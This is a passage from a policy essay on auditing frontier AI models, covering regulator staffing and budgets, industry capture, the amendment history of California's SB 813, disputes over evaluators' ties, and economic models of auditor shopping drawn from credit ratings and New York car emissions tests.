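Stein and colleagues conclude that a large jurisdiction may need hundreds of people for supervision, and call their figures rough first approximations. The two extremes, from nuclear power and accounting, deserve the least weight. The nuclear figure is scaled up from a few dozen people in a tiny market. The accounting figure counts two officials at the Securities and Exchange Commission but omits the hundreds of people at the separate oversight board that inspects accounting firms, so it greatly understates the staff needed. Revenue is also a doubtful basis for estimating staff, because the number of audits might not change if customers paid four times as much for the same ten models.

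The researchers also asked 11 specialists from companies, regulators, universities and non-profits how many people each kind of audit takes. For an audit of one model where the risks are critical, reviewing the developer's risk management system would take one or two people up to four weeks. Having experts attack the model would take 10 to 100 people a month, and judging the results of all the model tests would take another 3 to 20 people. These estimates go against the idea that metrics suit agencies with few skilled staff, because inspecting documents takes less staff time than measuring dangerous behaviour, even if a finished score is easier to read than an auditor's report.

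### The agencies that exist

CAISI falls well short of these numbers. It had about $15 million for the 2026 fiscal year, according to IFP. In IFP's cost model, a specialist on the top step of the ordinary federal pay scale earns $195,200 and costs about $350,000 including overheads. CAISI could therefore afford about 43 such specialists if it spent nothing on computing power or contractors. IFP thinks senior researchers would need higher pay than the scale allows, because AI companies compete for them.

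The administration has requested $27 million for CAISI for 2027. IFP estimates that CAISI would need $84 million a year, enough for at most 240 people, to do everything the administration's AI plan expects of it. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsors a bill to establish the centre in law, thinks it needs close to $100 million, FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports. A House committee advanced the bill in June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

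More money wouldn't solve every problem at CAISI. In June, Senator Budd's office (2026) wrote to the White House about reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its test findings. CAISI's director resigned in July after three months, and the head of its parent agency took over temporarily (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). By November, the centre still had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026).

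Supervising auditors isn't among CAISI's priorities either. A presentation by CAISI's parent agency, NIST (2026), lists five: spreading AI through the American economy, encouraging its adoption abroad, tracking competition with China, supporting secure deployment and protecting American AI from adversaries. Staff who test models for these purposes would still be useful to an audit regulator.

Britain has invested more. In 2025 its AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff and advertised most posts at £65,000 to £145,000 a year. IFP calculates that the United States would spend $850 million a year on such a centre if it devoted the same share of its government budget. The British institute has the skills to help write a metric, but it has no legal power to enforce one. The government set it up to do research, not to regulate, and it has relied on companies' cooperation for access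 to unreleased models.

In the United States, these legal duties have gone mainly to state agencies that specialise in other work. California's Government Operations Agency, which must designate IVOs, oversees the state's own technology, purchasing and personnel. Connecticut's consumer protection department, which is responsible for the state's pilot, also licenses building trades and regulates gambling. New York City assigned enforcement of its bias audit law to a similar department, which missed most of the possible violations that the state comptroller's staff found.

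These agencies don't need hundreds of specialists if they leave the testing to others. If a state checked the evidence behind private audits of ten frontier models a year, and each check took 3 to 20 people a month, it would need about 2.5 to 17 full-time specialists. At IFP's cost per person, the state would pay roughly $0.9 million to $6 million a year, which it could recover through fees. The team could check both kinds of audit, but it couldn't also attack the models itself or keep rewriting the tests.

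An agency that doesn't hire such a team can still consult outsiders, as California's agency must. But officials without their own specialists will find it hard to tell when a company engineer's technical objection to a strict threshold is also commercially motivated.

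## Can companies and other interest groups bend the standard?

Officials need to hear technical objections, and a company engineer who objects to a strict threshold may be right. The danger is capture, in which an interest group steers a regulator, auditor or standard toward its own ends and away from the public's. The economist George Stigler set out the modern theory in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), arguing that industries often seek regulation and get it designed mainly for their own benefit.

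Companies have more reason than the public to take part in setting the standard, which explains much of their influence. Suppose a stricter biology test would cost six developers $20 million a year each, and would be worth $10 a year to each of 130 million American households. The public would gain $1.3 billion, more than ten times what the developers would lose. But each developer could sensibly spend millions on fighting the test, while a household that spent an afternoon reading the proposal would lose more than $10 worth of time. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) likewise argues that the difficulty of getting informed and organised prevents a scattered public from matching the pressure of a well-funded industry.

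The theory predicts pressure, but the pressure may fail if a scandal draws the public's attention or rich companies disagree with one another. Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, therefore call something capture only if industry influence produced an outcome that harms the public interest. By this definition, failed lobbying isn't capture, and neither is advice that improves the rule.

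### How companies influence AI policy

Wei and colleagues group the direct ways companies influence officials into four types. Companies lobby officials and take part in consultations. They shape officials' incentives, for example through donations or the prospect of a job in the industry. They influence what officials know and which problems they think about. Finally, officials may come to share the companies' outlook because they have similar backgrounds, move in the same circles or admire the people who build the technology. Companies can also work indirectly through academics, journalists and private regulators, which could include auditors.

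In early 2024, the researchers held 17 interviews with AI policy experts. Agenda-setting came up in 15 of them, advocacy in 13, influence through academics in ten and the management of information in nine. Most experts worried that companies would get weak rules or none at all, but most did not think that companies had already captured American policy on general-purpose AI. The interviews record what informed people had noticed, not how often attempts at influence succeeded. The interviewer showed the experts a table of possible channels of influence before asking which ones mattered, and this may have prompted some of the answers. None of the experts worked for a company that develops general-purpose models.

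In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) searched news articles about major AI events. They identified 27 established patterns of corporate capture, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*. News articles are good evidence that companies tried to influence a rule, but weaker evidence that the rule would have been different if they hadn't.

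Influence through public comments is easier to measure. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) examined 2,664 comments on 40 US federal proposals and requests for information on AI. For a given length, business comments contained less evidence, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and legal sources. If companies were swamping officials with technical material, their comments should have contained more of it than other people's, so the result counts against the idea that companies capture AI rules through public comments alone. But the study counted citations and did not cover private meetings. A company may also sway an official with an uncited claim about its own model that no outsider can check.

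### When influence can enter

Companies facing metric-based audits have most to gain from influencing the choice of test and threshold, which a legislature or agency can make once and in public. In a process-only audit, the auditor must repeatedly decide what counts as "adequate" or "material", so a client can try to influence those decisions in every engagement. Ten developers audited annually for five years would have 50 such engagements, and outsiders would see few of the conversations.

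The standard reply is that a captured metric does more damage than a lenient auditor because it binds every auditor. If companies get the required refusal rate lowered from 99 to 98 percent, even the strictest auditor must pass a model that complies with 2 percent of dangerous requests. Under a process-only regime, one strict auditor can still write a critical report, which may embarrass the lenient ones.

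This reply is stronger for the test than for the threshold. If companies weaken only the threshold and the auditor publishes a score of 98.3 percent, everyone can see that the model would have failed the old standard, and critics can campaign to restore it. But if companies weaken the test, for example by leaving out requests that an attacker has split into several innocent-looking messages, every model may score 99.9 percent, and nobody will know how the models would have done on better questions. A legislature that can protect only one of the two from industry pressure should therefore protect the test.

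Europe's road tests for cars are an example of governments weakening a threshold in public. In October 2015, a month after the Volkswagen scandal broke, national governments agreed that diesel cars in the new tests could at first emit up to 2.1 times the legal limit for nitrogen oxides, and later 1.5 times. Carmakers had pressed for leeway. Some was reasonable because portable instruments are less accurate than laboratory ones, but critics thought this was far too much. The rule bound every tester in the European Union, as the reply predicts. Because the multipliers were published, opponents could also challenge them. Paris, Brussels and Madrid sued, and a court annulled the multipliers in 2018. A higher court reversed that decision in 2022, ruling that the cities had no right to sue.

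Companies can influence a metric more than once, because models change quickly and each revision of the test gives them another chance. They can also try to avoid both metric-based and process-only audits by changing which models must be audited. Interviewees told Wei and colleagues about attempts to raise the amount of computing power that defines an advanced model under the EU's AI Act.

### Pressure for stricter rules

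Capture can also make rules too strict. In Stigler's theory, established companies may welcome a costly requirement if it hurts their rivals more. A $5 million audit would take 0.01 percent of annual revenue for a developer that earns $50 billion, but a quarter for a start-up that earns $20 million. The developer might accept the expense to drive the start-up out of the market.

OpenAI and Anthropic both publicly supported the Illinois audit law, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). The law exempts companies with annual revenue of $500 million or less, so it would be a poor way to exclude start-ups. We can't tell from the two companies' support alone whether they wanted a predictable rule, believed that audits reduce risk, or judged that an audit against their own frameworks would be a small burden.

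Accusations of capture can also be self-interested. Wei and colleagues question whether some companies that make these accusations are sincere, since a company that wants no rules benefits if the public sees every audit requirement as a trick by its larger rivals.

Groups outside the AI industry may also want strict rules to protect their own interests. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) names education, healthcare, law and the media among the fields whose economic interests AI may challenge. A lawyers' association might demand that a legal chatbot answer 1,000 questions without a single mistake. Because this standard is a metric, someone could check whether it is reasonable by giving the same questions to 50 lawyers and publishing their scores. It would be harder to expose an association that persuaded process-only auditors to find every chatbot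 developer's review procedures "inadequate".

Auditors have their own interest in these laws, because any law that requires audits creates customers for them and a licence keeps out competitors. The sponsor of California's SB 813 was Fathom, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes as "an entity with hopes of becoming" one of the certifiers the bill would create. Fathom estimated that only a handful of organisations, including itself, had the necessary expertise. Some opponents doubted that anyone else in the country could qualify. Since Fathom stood to benefit, legislators had good reason to check its estimate independently, though it may have been right, and people who believe in audits are the most likely to want to conduct them.

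### How SB 813 changed

SB 813 began in February 2025 as a bill about occupational therapists' records, but in March Sen. McNerney replaced the whole text. The new version required the attorney general to designate at least one private certifier of AI systems, and the attorney general could not modify the certifier's plan. If a certified system injured someone or damaged property, its developer would have a complete defence in court unless the misconduct was intentional.

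Fathom and 21 individuals supported this version. The trade group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it because they worried that the certifiers would exclude industry's views. The Consumer Attorneys of California, together with children's and technology-accountability groups, opposed it because it protected developers from lawsuits. McNerney agreed to reduce this protection to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which an injured person could rebut, as the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) records. The bill then stalled in that committee.

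By January 2026, McNerney had removed the presumption too. A new state commission would designate the certifiers, now called IVOs, according to a Senate floor analysis. Fathom still supported the bill. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and the Abundance Institute joined the opponents, but the Senate passed the bill 31 to 7.

In June the bill moved closer to a metric-based scheme. A seven-person commission, with two members from companies that develop or deploy AI, would itself write two levels of standards. A system would meet the minimum standard if it satisfied the safety, reliability and other requirements of state law, and the advanced standard if it did substantially better. The bill set no numbers, but the commission could have chosen a refusal test with a threshold of 99 percent.

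This version attracted more support, including from AI safety, privacy and children's groups and the philanthropic Omidyar Network. The Consumer Attorneys were no longer among the registered opponents. TechNet still opposed the bill and warned that companies would face conflicting rules in different states. The Chamber of Commerce opposed it unless amended, arguing that seven people could not know enough to oversee standards for fields as different as healthcare and finance.

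On 24 August, McNerney removed the commission and the state standards from the bill. The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, welcomed those changes the next day but still opposed the bill. It thought a state scheme for IVOs was premature and the tests of their competence were too weak. It also feared that companies would feel forced to buy "voluntary" audits because courts could take them into account.

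Two days later, further amendments changed what auditors would check and how they could earn money, according to the successive texts on CalMatters's page for the bill. In the version of 24 August, an audit assessed whether a system "meets minimum safety, efficacy, reliability, or security requirements" under state law. From 26 August, it assessed the internal controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law. The earlier text also barred an IVO from any financial dependence on the company it assessed. The later one dropped the word "financial" and allowed payment at market rates. It also required applicants to show that they were competent, so not every change was a concession to industry at the public's expense.

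The Assembly passed the bill on 30 August by 67 votes to 6, and the Senate accepted the changes the same day without a vote against.

The August amendments gave the trade groups much of what they wanted and moved the law from measured safety toward process, but that doesn't prove capture. The Chamber's point about expertise was serious, because state agencies have few specialists. Legislators may also have wanted to avoid the cost of a new commission, or a veto from Governor Newsom, who had rejected two earlier AI safety bills. And the Business Software Alliance failed to stop the state from designating IVOs. Showing capture would require evidence that industry pressure caused the changes and that the public would have been better off with the June version.

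The episode also shows that opponents can have little time to respond to changes in a public standard, even when the changes themselves are public. Anyone can compare the versions of the bill line by line, which nobody can do with an auditor's private conversations. But the Assembly suspended some of its rules to advance the bill, and LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026) lists no committee hearing in the six days between the first August rewrite of the standards and the final votes.

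The enacted law lets each IVO choose its methods, so companies that want a weaker standard can now seek one in several ways. They can send engineers to the state's working groups, encourage a sympathetic organisation to apply to become an IVO, or choose the IVO whose methods suit them.

### The dispute over evaluators' ties

Evaluators can also share an outlook with the companies they assess, or with a movement that has views on AI policy. In September 2026, companies and officials were discussing who should check advanced AI. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some White House officials and AI executives thought several existing evaluators were too close to the leading developers. Critics also pointed to the evaluators' ties with effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good and has put a lot of effort into reducing catastrophic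 risks from AI.

Much of the criticism concerned people at METR, which had investigated an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One of the lead outside investigators was married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. An Anthropic employee had also left to work at METR. METR replied that it takes no funding from frontier developers and that Christiano joined the board only after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials added that the research community has always been small and that people from the developers are well placed to evaluate models.

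METR's answer about timing deals with only part of the concern, since a couple may know about a possible appointment before it is announced. But nothing in Curi's report suggests that the relationship affected the findings. The argument about expertise is stronger, because an evaluator who has never worked near a frontier model may not know which questions to ask, and a rule against all such ties would exclude many of the people who do.

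The two alleged biases would also lead to different mistakes. Someone with friends or job prospects at a developer might be too lenient toward it, while someone committed to reducing catastrophic risk might exaggerate the danger. METR's reviews of Anthropic don't fit either pattern neatly, because METR agreed that the risk was low but was sometimes stricter than the company. But a few reviews of one company can't rule out bias.

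Replacements for these evaluators would have interests of their own. Curi mentions Booz Allen, a defence and technology contractor that evaluates AI systems for clients and so has a reason to please them. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns xAI, suggested that American and Chinese developers review one another's models. A competitor would have the expertise and little reason to be lenient, but it might exaggerate a rival's faults or learn the rival's secrets.

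These ties matter less in a metric-based audit. A believer in catastrophic risk and a sceptic who run the same biology test should report nearly the same refusal rate, but they may sincerely disagree about how serious a gap in a threat model is. People with views about the danger still have to decide whether a 99 percent refusal rate is enough, but they decide this for all developers at once, before anyone knows which company it will hurt.

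## Why might competing auditors lower their standards?

A standard can weaken in practice if developers can choose among auditors, even if no interest group has influenced the standard itself. Economists have identified two reasons, mostly by studying credit rating agencies, which grade how likely borrowers are to repay. One is auditor shopping, in which a client looks for the auditor who will give the most favourable verdict. This can mislead the public even if every auditor is honest. The other is that auditors may knowingly pass bad clients to keep their business. This can lead to a race to the bottom, in which each auditor lowers its standards because its rivals might lower theirs.

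### Honest auditors who disagree

Skreta and Veldkamp (2009) argue that credit ratings became too generous in the years before the financial crisis because the rated assets had grown more complex. Issuers had paid for their own ratings since the 1970s, so that practice alone does not explain the timing. In their model, each agency gives an honest forecast of an asset's value, which is too high as often as it is too low. Forecasts for a simple asset nearly agree, so an issuer gains little by asking a second agency. Forecasts for a complex asset differ more, so an issuer that collects several and publishes only the highest will usually publish one that is too high, even though every agency forecast honestly.

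The same thing can happen with AI audits. Suppose each auditor gives a developer a safety score and passes any score above a bar. The score is the developer's true quality plus a random error, which follows a bell curve and averages zero. The standard deviation measures how large the errors usually are. A developer whose true quality is one standard deviation below the bar passes only if the auditor errs in its favour by more than that, which happens 16 percent of the time. If the developer can try *n* auditors and show only the best result, its chance of passing is

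1 − (1 − 0.16)ⁿ

If the auditors' errors were half as large, the same developer would be two standard deviations below the bar, and a single auditor would pass it about 2 percent of the time.

| Auditors tried | Chance of passing | Chance if errors are half as large |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 2% |
| 3 | 40% | 7% |
| 5 | 58% | 11% |

Auditor discretion and competition between auditors worsen each other's effects. Going from one auditor to five raises the bad developer's chance of passing by 42 percentage points when errors are large, but by only 9 when they are small.

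Errors are likely to be larger in a process-only audit than in a metric-based one, because one honest auditor may find that a developer has "substantially complied" and another may not. Longer interviews won't make a strict auditor and a lenient one agree about which deviations are "material". In a metric-based audit with a fixed test, most of the error is due to chance, and a regulator can halve that chance error by requiring four times as many questions. If auditors can choose their own questions, however, much of the variation between them returns.

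Shopping also makes a pass less informative. Suppose half of all developers are one standard deviation above the bar and half are one below. If each gets a single audit, 84 percent of those that pass are above the bar. If each can try five auditors and hide the failures, the figure is 63 percent. A reader who knows about shopping can allow for it, but can't recover the missing verdicts. The five audits would be very informative if all the results were public, because a developer below the bar would pass three or more only about 3 percent of the time.

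These figures assume that the auditors make independent mistakes. Auditors who read the same misleading test plan may all be fooled in the same way, so a developer gains less by trying another one. If half the variance in the auditors' errors is shared, the bad developer's chance with five auditors falls from 58 percent to about 41 percent.

Some auditors are also consistently more lenient than others, and clients learn which. Suppose three auditors start with 30 borderline clients each. Each year, the strictest passes 10 percent of its borderline clients, the second 20 percent and the most lenient 60 percent. Clients that pass stay with their auditor, and those that fail move at random to one of the other two. In the long run, the most lenient auditor has about half of the 90 clients, and the overall pass rate has risen from 30 to 38 percent even though no auditor has changed its standards.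 The two stricter auditors have lost business, which gives them a reason to lower their standards.

### When passing a bad client pays

An auditor who knows that a client should fail can still gain by passing it. The risk is that someone exposes the false verdict and nobody trusts the auditor again. Passing the client pays if

*G* > *p* × *V*

where *G* is the gain, *p* is the chance of exposure and *V* is the value today of the future profit the auditor would lose.

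Suppose six developers each buy a voluntary audit every year, and each audit earns the auditor $1 million in profit. A developer that learns it is about to fail will cancel that year's audit, so passing it is worth $1 million to the auditor. An auditor with all six clients makes $6 million a year, and its future profit is worth $60 million if valued at ten times that amount. If exposure would wipe out that future profit, passing the failing client pays only when the chance of exposure is below 1.7 percent. If three auditors have two clients each, each has only $20 million to lose, and the limit rises to 5 percent. At a 3 percent chance of exposure, the single auditor would refuse to pass the client because it would expect to lose $1.8 million, but any of the three competitors would expect to lose only $600,000 and would pass it.

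Lower prices weaken the deterrent only if part of the gain doesn't shrink with them, for instance because the client also offers the auditor a consulting contract. If competition just halved the profit on every audit, the gain and the possible loss would both halve, and the limit would stay at 5 percent.

An auditor is much more tempted to pass a client if failing it means losing it for good. Passing it then protects this year's $1 million and future income worth $10 million. The table shows how likely exposure must be to deter an auditor that can't replace the client.

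| Auditors | Clients each | Future profit at stake | Client cancels for one year | Client leaves for good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | $60 million | 1.7% | 18% |
| 3 | 2 | $20 million | 5% | 55% |
| 6 | 1 | $10 million | 10% | Even certain exposure is not enough |

The deterrent in every row is weaker if only a rare catastrophe would expose the false pass. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe in the year the audit covers is one in 1,000. Even the single auditor, with $60 million to lose, would then expect to lose only $60,000. It would need more than $1 billion in future profit to be deterred from taking the $1 million. After a catastrophe, investigators would also have to show that the auditor had known the pass was false. And an auditor can't lose more than it has, so it faces the same loss whether the disaster costs $1 billion or $100 billion.

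Auditors have more to fear under a metric because a false pass can be exposed before a disaster. If an agency reran one audit in ten and the rerun always revealed a false pass, each of the three competitors would expect to lose $2 million, more than the $1 million it could gain. But that wouldn't deter an auditor who expected the client to leave for good.

### What the credit rating models add

In *The Credit Ratings Game* (2012), Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro combined shopping and dishonesty in one model. In the model, half of investments are good and never default, and the others default with some probability. A rater receives a private signal that is right more often than wrong. The issuer sees the proposed rating first and pays only if it wants the rating published. Some investors understand the rater's incentives, while others take every rating at face value. If an investment defaults,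 investors learn whether the rater reported its signal truthfully, and if it didn't, they ignore its future ratings.

As in the formula above, a rater inflates its rating when the fee exceeds the expected loss from exposure. More surprisingly, two honest raters serve the economy worse than one. If each rater's signal is right 80 percent of the time, a bad investment has a 20 percent chance of a good rating from one rater and a 36 percent chance of at least one from two. The issuer can then hide the bad rating and charge trusting investors a high price, which drives better-informed investors away. Two honest raters are still better than one that inflates, so in this model dishonest rating does more damage than issuers shopping for a good rating.

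Bolton and colleagues are less clear that competition makes raters dishonest. A second good rating is worth less to an issuer than the first, so competing raters gain less by inflating, but they also have less future profit to lose. In a version of the model with two periods, these effects cancel out. A rater tells the truth in the first period only if future profit matters to it more than

1 / (*e* × *d*)

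times as much as present profit, where *e* is the accuracy of its signal and *d* is the chance that a bad investment defaults. The condition is the same for one rater and for two. With 90 percent accuracy and a 20 percent chance of default, the future has to count about 5.6 times as much as the present. If bad investments defaulted only once in 1,000 times, it would have to count about 1,100 times as much. In this version, competition does harm only through shopping, while rare failures encourage dishonesty with or without competition.

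The result about honest raters depends on enough investors being trusting, since an issuer gains nothing by shopping for ratings if every investor accounts for it. An insurer may ask how many auditors a developer approached, but most users of a chatbot won't. The people an AI catastrophe might hurt may not be customers, in which case they can't protect themselves by refusing to buy.

In *Rating the raters*, Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009) modelled a rater with no competitors and found that it can become lax too. Investors can't tell whether the rater is always honest or honest only when it is profitable, so they judge it by its record. Concern for its reputation keeps the rater truthful only if enough of its income comes from something other than rating complex products. Otherwise, it builds a good reputation with accurate ratings and then exploits it by selling inflated ones. To prevent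 this, Mathis and colleagues proposed a "platform-pays" system, in which the issuer no longer pays the rater directly.

This suggests that large accounting firms may have an advantage as AI auditors. A firm that earns 1 percent of its income from AI would put the other 99 percent at risk by signing a false report. A specialist start-up that audits only AI developers has much less to lose, although it may be better at finding problems.

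*Ratings Quality Over the Business Cycle*, by Bar-Isaac and Shapiro, models ratings under changing economic conditions and finds that they become less accurate when fees are high, when raters must compete hard for analysts and when defaults are rare. These conditions are typical of a boom, and AI auditing in late 2026 resembles one. Developers have plenty of money for fees, they recruit the same engineers that auditors need, and no AI catastrophe has yet tested an auditor's verdict.

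Other economists have more confidence in reputation. In *Rating Agencies*, Cole and Cooley conclude that reputation makes ratings reflect sound assessments even when issuers pay for them, except for a distortion that arises because issuers can withhold ratings. They put more of the blame on regulators who relied on ratings. When a rule makes a good rating valuable in itself, an issuer will pay for one even if investors don't believe it. An audit law can create similar demand if passing brings a legal benefit.

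The effect of competition also depends on whether auditors need the client's permission. In a model by Wang and Xu (2015), competition makes ratings less accurate when issuers pay for them. But competition reduces rating inflation if raters can also publish ratings that nobody ordered, and every rater tells the truth if a third party pays. Anyone with access to a released AI model can run a refusal test on it and publish the score, but a process-only audit needs the developer's permission because outsiders can't read internal records such as the minutes of its risk committee.

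### Few clients, few auditors

AI differs from the bond market in ways that matter to these models. Only six companies signed the White House accord, so a specialist auditor might depend on one or two of them for most of its income. That would put it near the bottom of the table above, where the threat of losing a client for good outweighs almost any chance of exposure. Bolton and colleagues also found that raters are more likely to inflate ratings for large and repeat issuers. An annual audit makes every developer a repeat client, but it also lets the auditor learn how the company works. An auditor in its third year might notice things that a newcomer would miss.

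The shortage of auditors helps in some ways. A developer one standard deviation below the bar has a 29 percent chance of passing if it can find only two qualified auditors, compared with 58 percent if it can find five. A busy auditor also loses little by refusing a client, because another is waiting. With all the accord's signatories hiring at once, good auditors may for a while have more offers than they can accept. But high fees will attract new firms, which have no reputation to lose.

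Secrecy makes both mechanisms worse. A developer could ask five firms for confidential preliminary reviews and then hire the most favourable one. Readers of the published report would have no way of knowing about the other four. Secrecy also makes a lax audit less likely to be exposed, because outsiders can't challenge a verdict without the evidence.

### The case for competition

These models leave out two of the usual benefits of competition, lower prices and better methods. Those benefits matter a great deal to Hadfield and Clark, who think regulators need tools as sophisticated as the AI systems they oversee and doubt that public agencies will build such tools. Hadfield and Clark propose regulatory markets, in which a government licenses private regulators and requires companies to buy oversight from them.

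The government sets the outcomes that private regulators must achieve. These might be metrics, such as how often a bank's system approves fraudulent transactions, or principles, such as a "reasonably low" incidence of accidents in self-driving cars. Each regulator then decides how to achieve them. It could write rules and fine companies that break them, or build software that samples a bank's transactions automatically. Companies compare the regulators on cost and efficiency and can switch between them.

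The regulators are not supposed to compete on how well they protect the public. To get and keep a licence, each must show that its clients achieve the outcomes the government sets, so a regulator that goes easy on its clients to win business risks losing its licence. Clark and Hadfield's earlier *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) also proposed this rule.

Hadfield and Clark expect potential profits to draw investors and engineers into regulation. Engineers who now develop safety methods inside AI companies could start their own firms, and investors could back several approaches at once. Officials would get information from several regulators, each with a reason to report rivals that cheat. A regulator could also hold licences in many countries, which would give it more clients and spare developers a different regime in each. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which would be a client in such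 a market, but the argument about investment doesn't depend on that.

In one of their examples, which is close to the biology test, a government would require developers of frontier models to hire a licensed firm to attack their models and look for ways to get help with biological weapons. At first, a group of experts would license firms whose work "warrants high confidence" that a model isn't vulnerable to such attacks. Over time, the group could add specific metrics.

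Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that competition will be hard to sustain if only two or three companies develop a particular kind of AI, because each regulator needs several clients and must be at risk of losing some. They suggest limits on market share and rules that make it easier to switch regulators. But easier switching also makes a client's threat to leave more credible, so the government's threat to withdraw the regulator's licence has to be even stronger.

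*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, by Dean Ball, proposes a voluntary system in which a government commission would license several private bodies to write safety standards and audit their clients once a year. A certified developer would be protected from lawsuits over harm that other people cause by misusing its models, unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The first version of California's SB 813 to deal with AI offered a similar bargain. Ball wrote the paper in a personal capacity while he was a fellow at Fathom, the bill's sponsor.

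Ball prefers competing bodies to a central agency partly because an agency would give every interest group a single place to apply pressure. Competition should also limit how complicated and expensive the rules become, and let some bodies specialise, for example in models whose weights anyone can download. Ball opposes letting lawsuits over misuse set the standards, because judges and juries without expertise would write them one case at a time. People defrauded over the phone can't sue the telephone company, and Ball thinks AI is becoming the same kind of basic technology.

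To prevent a race to the bottom, Ball's proposal would give developers a reason to avoid certifiers known to be lax. Suppose companies A and B both choose the most lenient certifier, and B's model causes a major harm. The commission can then revoke the certifier's licence, in which case A loses its protection along with B.

If the protection is worth $50 million a year to A, and a lax certifier saves it $5 million a year, A will avoid that certifier only if it sees more than a 10 percent chance each year of losing the protection. A catastrophe that happens once in 1,000 years is too rare to create that much risk, so the commission would have to catch lax certifiers before anyone was hurt. Ball would let it audit certifiers and revoke the licence of one that ignores violations. But if most of the industry had chosen the same lax certifier, the commission might hesitate to revoke its licence,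 because doing so would expose all those companies to lawsuits at once.

The legal protection also gives developers less reason to hire a strict auditor. Without it, a developer could face a ruinous lawsuit, so it would want to know about its model's flaws. Protection also makes the certificate itself more valuable, and this combination worries Cole and Cooley. Ball allows for a compromise in which the full protection would cover only harms below some limit, such as $500 million in property damage. Developers would then still have a financial reason to look for their models' worst flaws.

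### If nobody can measure the outcome

Hadfield and Clark's rule against competing on quality works only if the government can tell a strict regulator from a lax one. For self-driving cars, it probably can. Suppose two private regulators each oversee cars that travel a billion miles a year, with 2,000 injury crashes under the first and 2,600 under the second. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about 140, so if the cars drive in similar conditions, officials have good evidence that the second regulator is laxer.

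They would have no such evidence about biological weapons. If the chance of an AI-assisted attack were one in 1,000 a year under the strict regulator and two in 1,000 under the lax one, both regulators would report no attacks in almost every year. Officials would wait centuries for a difference to appear.

A government could use a test score in place of the outcome. Hadfield and Clark describe a Chinese standard from 2024 that requires generative AI services to refuse at least 95 percent of a set of questions they should refuse, and no more than 5 percent of a set they should answer. Each set must contain at least 500 questions. Private regulators applying such a rule could compete on price and speed, but they would find it hard to compete on leniency if someone else wrote the questions. If the test were a poor guide to real harm, competition would help developers find the cheapest way to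 pass it. Hadfield and Clark say the Chinese rule's effect on the quality and cost of AI systems is still unknown.

Public experts could instead judge whether a private regulator's work justifies "high confidence". They would have a lot of discretion, but private regulators couldn't shop for a better verdict, because the experts' body would have no competitors and wouldn't depend on applicants for fees. The experts would need to understand the technology nearly as well as the private regulators do. Hadfield and Clark accept that governments would still have to recruit specialists, but hope that overseeing five or ten regulators will be easier than overseeing 1,000 companies. At the frontier, it would be only slightly easier, because officials able to judge three regulators' methods could probably examine six developers themselves.

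Ball would wait to set outcome targets until more data on harm are available. Legislators could then judge certifiers by, for example, the number of incidents in which their clients' models led to injury or property damage. Outcome targets might work fairly soon for fraud, which is common enough to count. In the scheme's first years, the commission would have to look for negligence without a measured outcome, so certifiers could compete by being lenient.

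California's SB 813 has the same gap. The enacted law lets each IVO propose its own metrics, so an IVO could attract clients by choosing an easier test, unless the agency that designates it recognised that the test was too easy.

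## What happened where inspectors and raters competed for clients?

Standards often fell where inspectors competed for clients, but not always. In New York and Sweden, car inspection stations with more rivals passed more cars. The evidence on credit ratings conflicts, and one rating agency entered a new market with stricter standards than the incumbent. A fixed test helped where it was hard for inspectors to manipulate.

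### Car emissions tests in New York

Most American states that test car emissions leave the work to private businesses. Pierce and Snyder, in *Discretion and Manipulation by Experts*, counted 27 states that license many competing firms and 11 that run their own stations. New York uses private garages, dealers and gas stations. During the years studied, the state fixed the price of a test at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so stations couldn't attract customers by charging less, but could do so by passing their cars. Owners whose cars failed were 11 percent less likely to return to the same station the next year, and many stations also hoped to sell their customers repairs.

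*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million vehicle tests at 11,423 stations from 2007 to 2010. The average station had 1.6 rivals within 0.2 miles. After adjustment for the cars' make, model, age and mileage, each extra rival within that distance was associated with a pass rate 0.09 percentage points higher. About 7 percent of cars failed, so this is roughly one extra pass for every 80 failures. Over the four years, that amounts to about 39,000 more passes than if no station had had a rival that close.

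The inspectors were supposed to rely on the car's own computer, not their judgment. The computer monitors the emissions controls and turns on a warning light when it detects a fault. If the light is on, the car fails. But a mechanic can erase the fault from the computer's memory shortly before the test. To make this harder, the computer has several indicators that stay "unset" until someone has driven the car for a while afterward. Cars built in 2000 or earlier could pass with up to two unset indicators, and newer cars with at most one.

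That small difference seems to have mattered, since an extra rival was associated with a rise of 0.25 percentage points in the pass rate for older cars and almost no change for newer ones. Bennett and colleagues cite an experiment at the University of California, Riverside, that helps explain this. When researchers erased the faults on failing cars, half the cars could pass under the two-indicator rule. Allowing only one unset indicator halved that opportunity. However, the New York comparison has a weakness because it covers all older and newer cars, not just those built around the time the rule changed. Newer cars generally fail less often, which leaves less room for leniency.

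Other details point to competition for customers. Having more stations nearby didn't make a station more lenient if it tested only its own organisation's vehicles, as some police departments and universities do. Nor did it make ordinary stations more lenient toward luxury cars, whose owners are less likely to switch stations. New stations responded to rivals more strongly than established ones, but the researchers estimated that a new station was stricter than an established one unless it had at least five rivals nearby.

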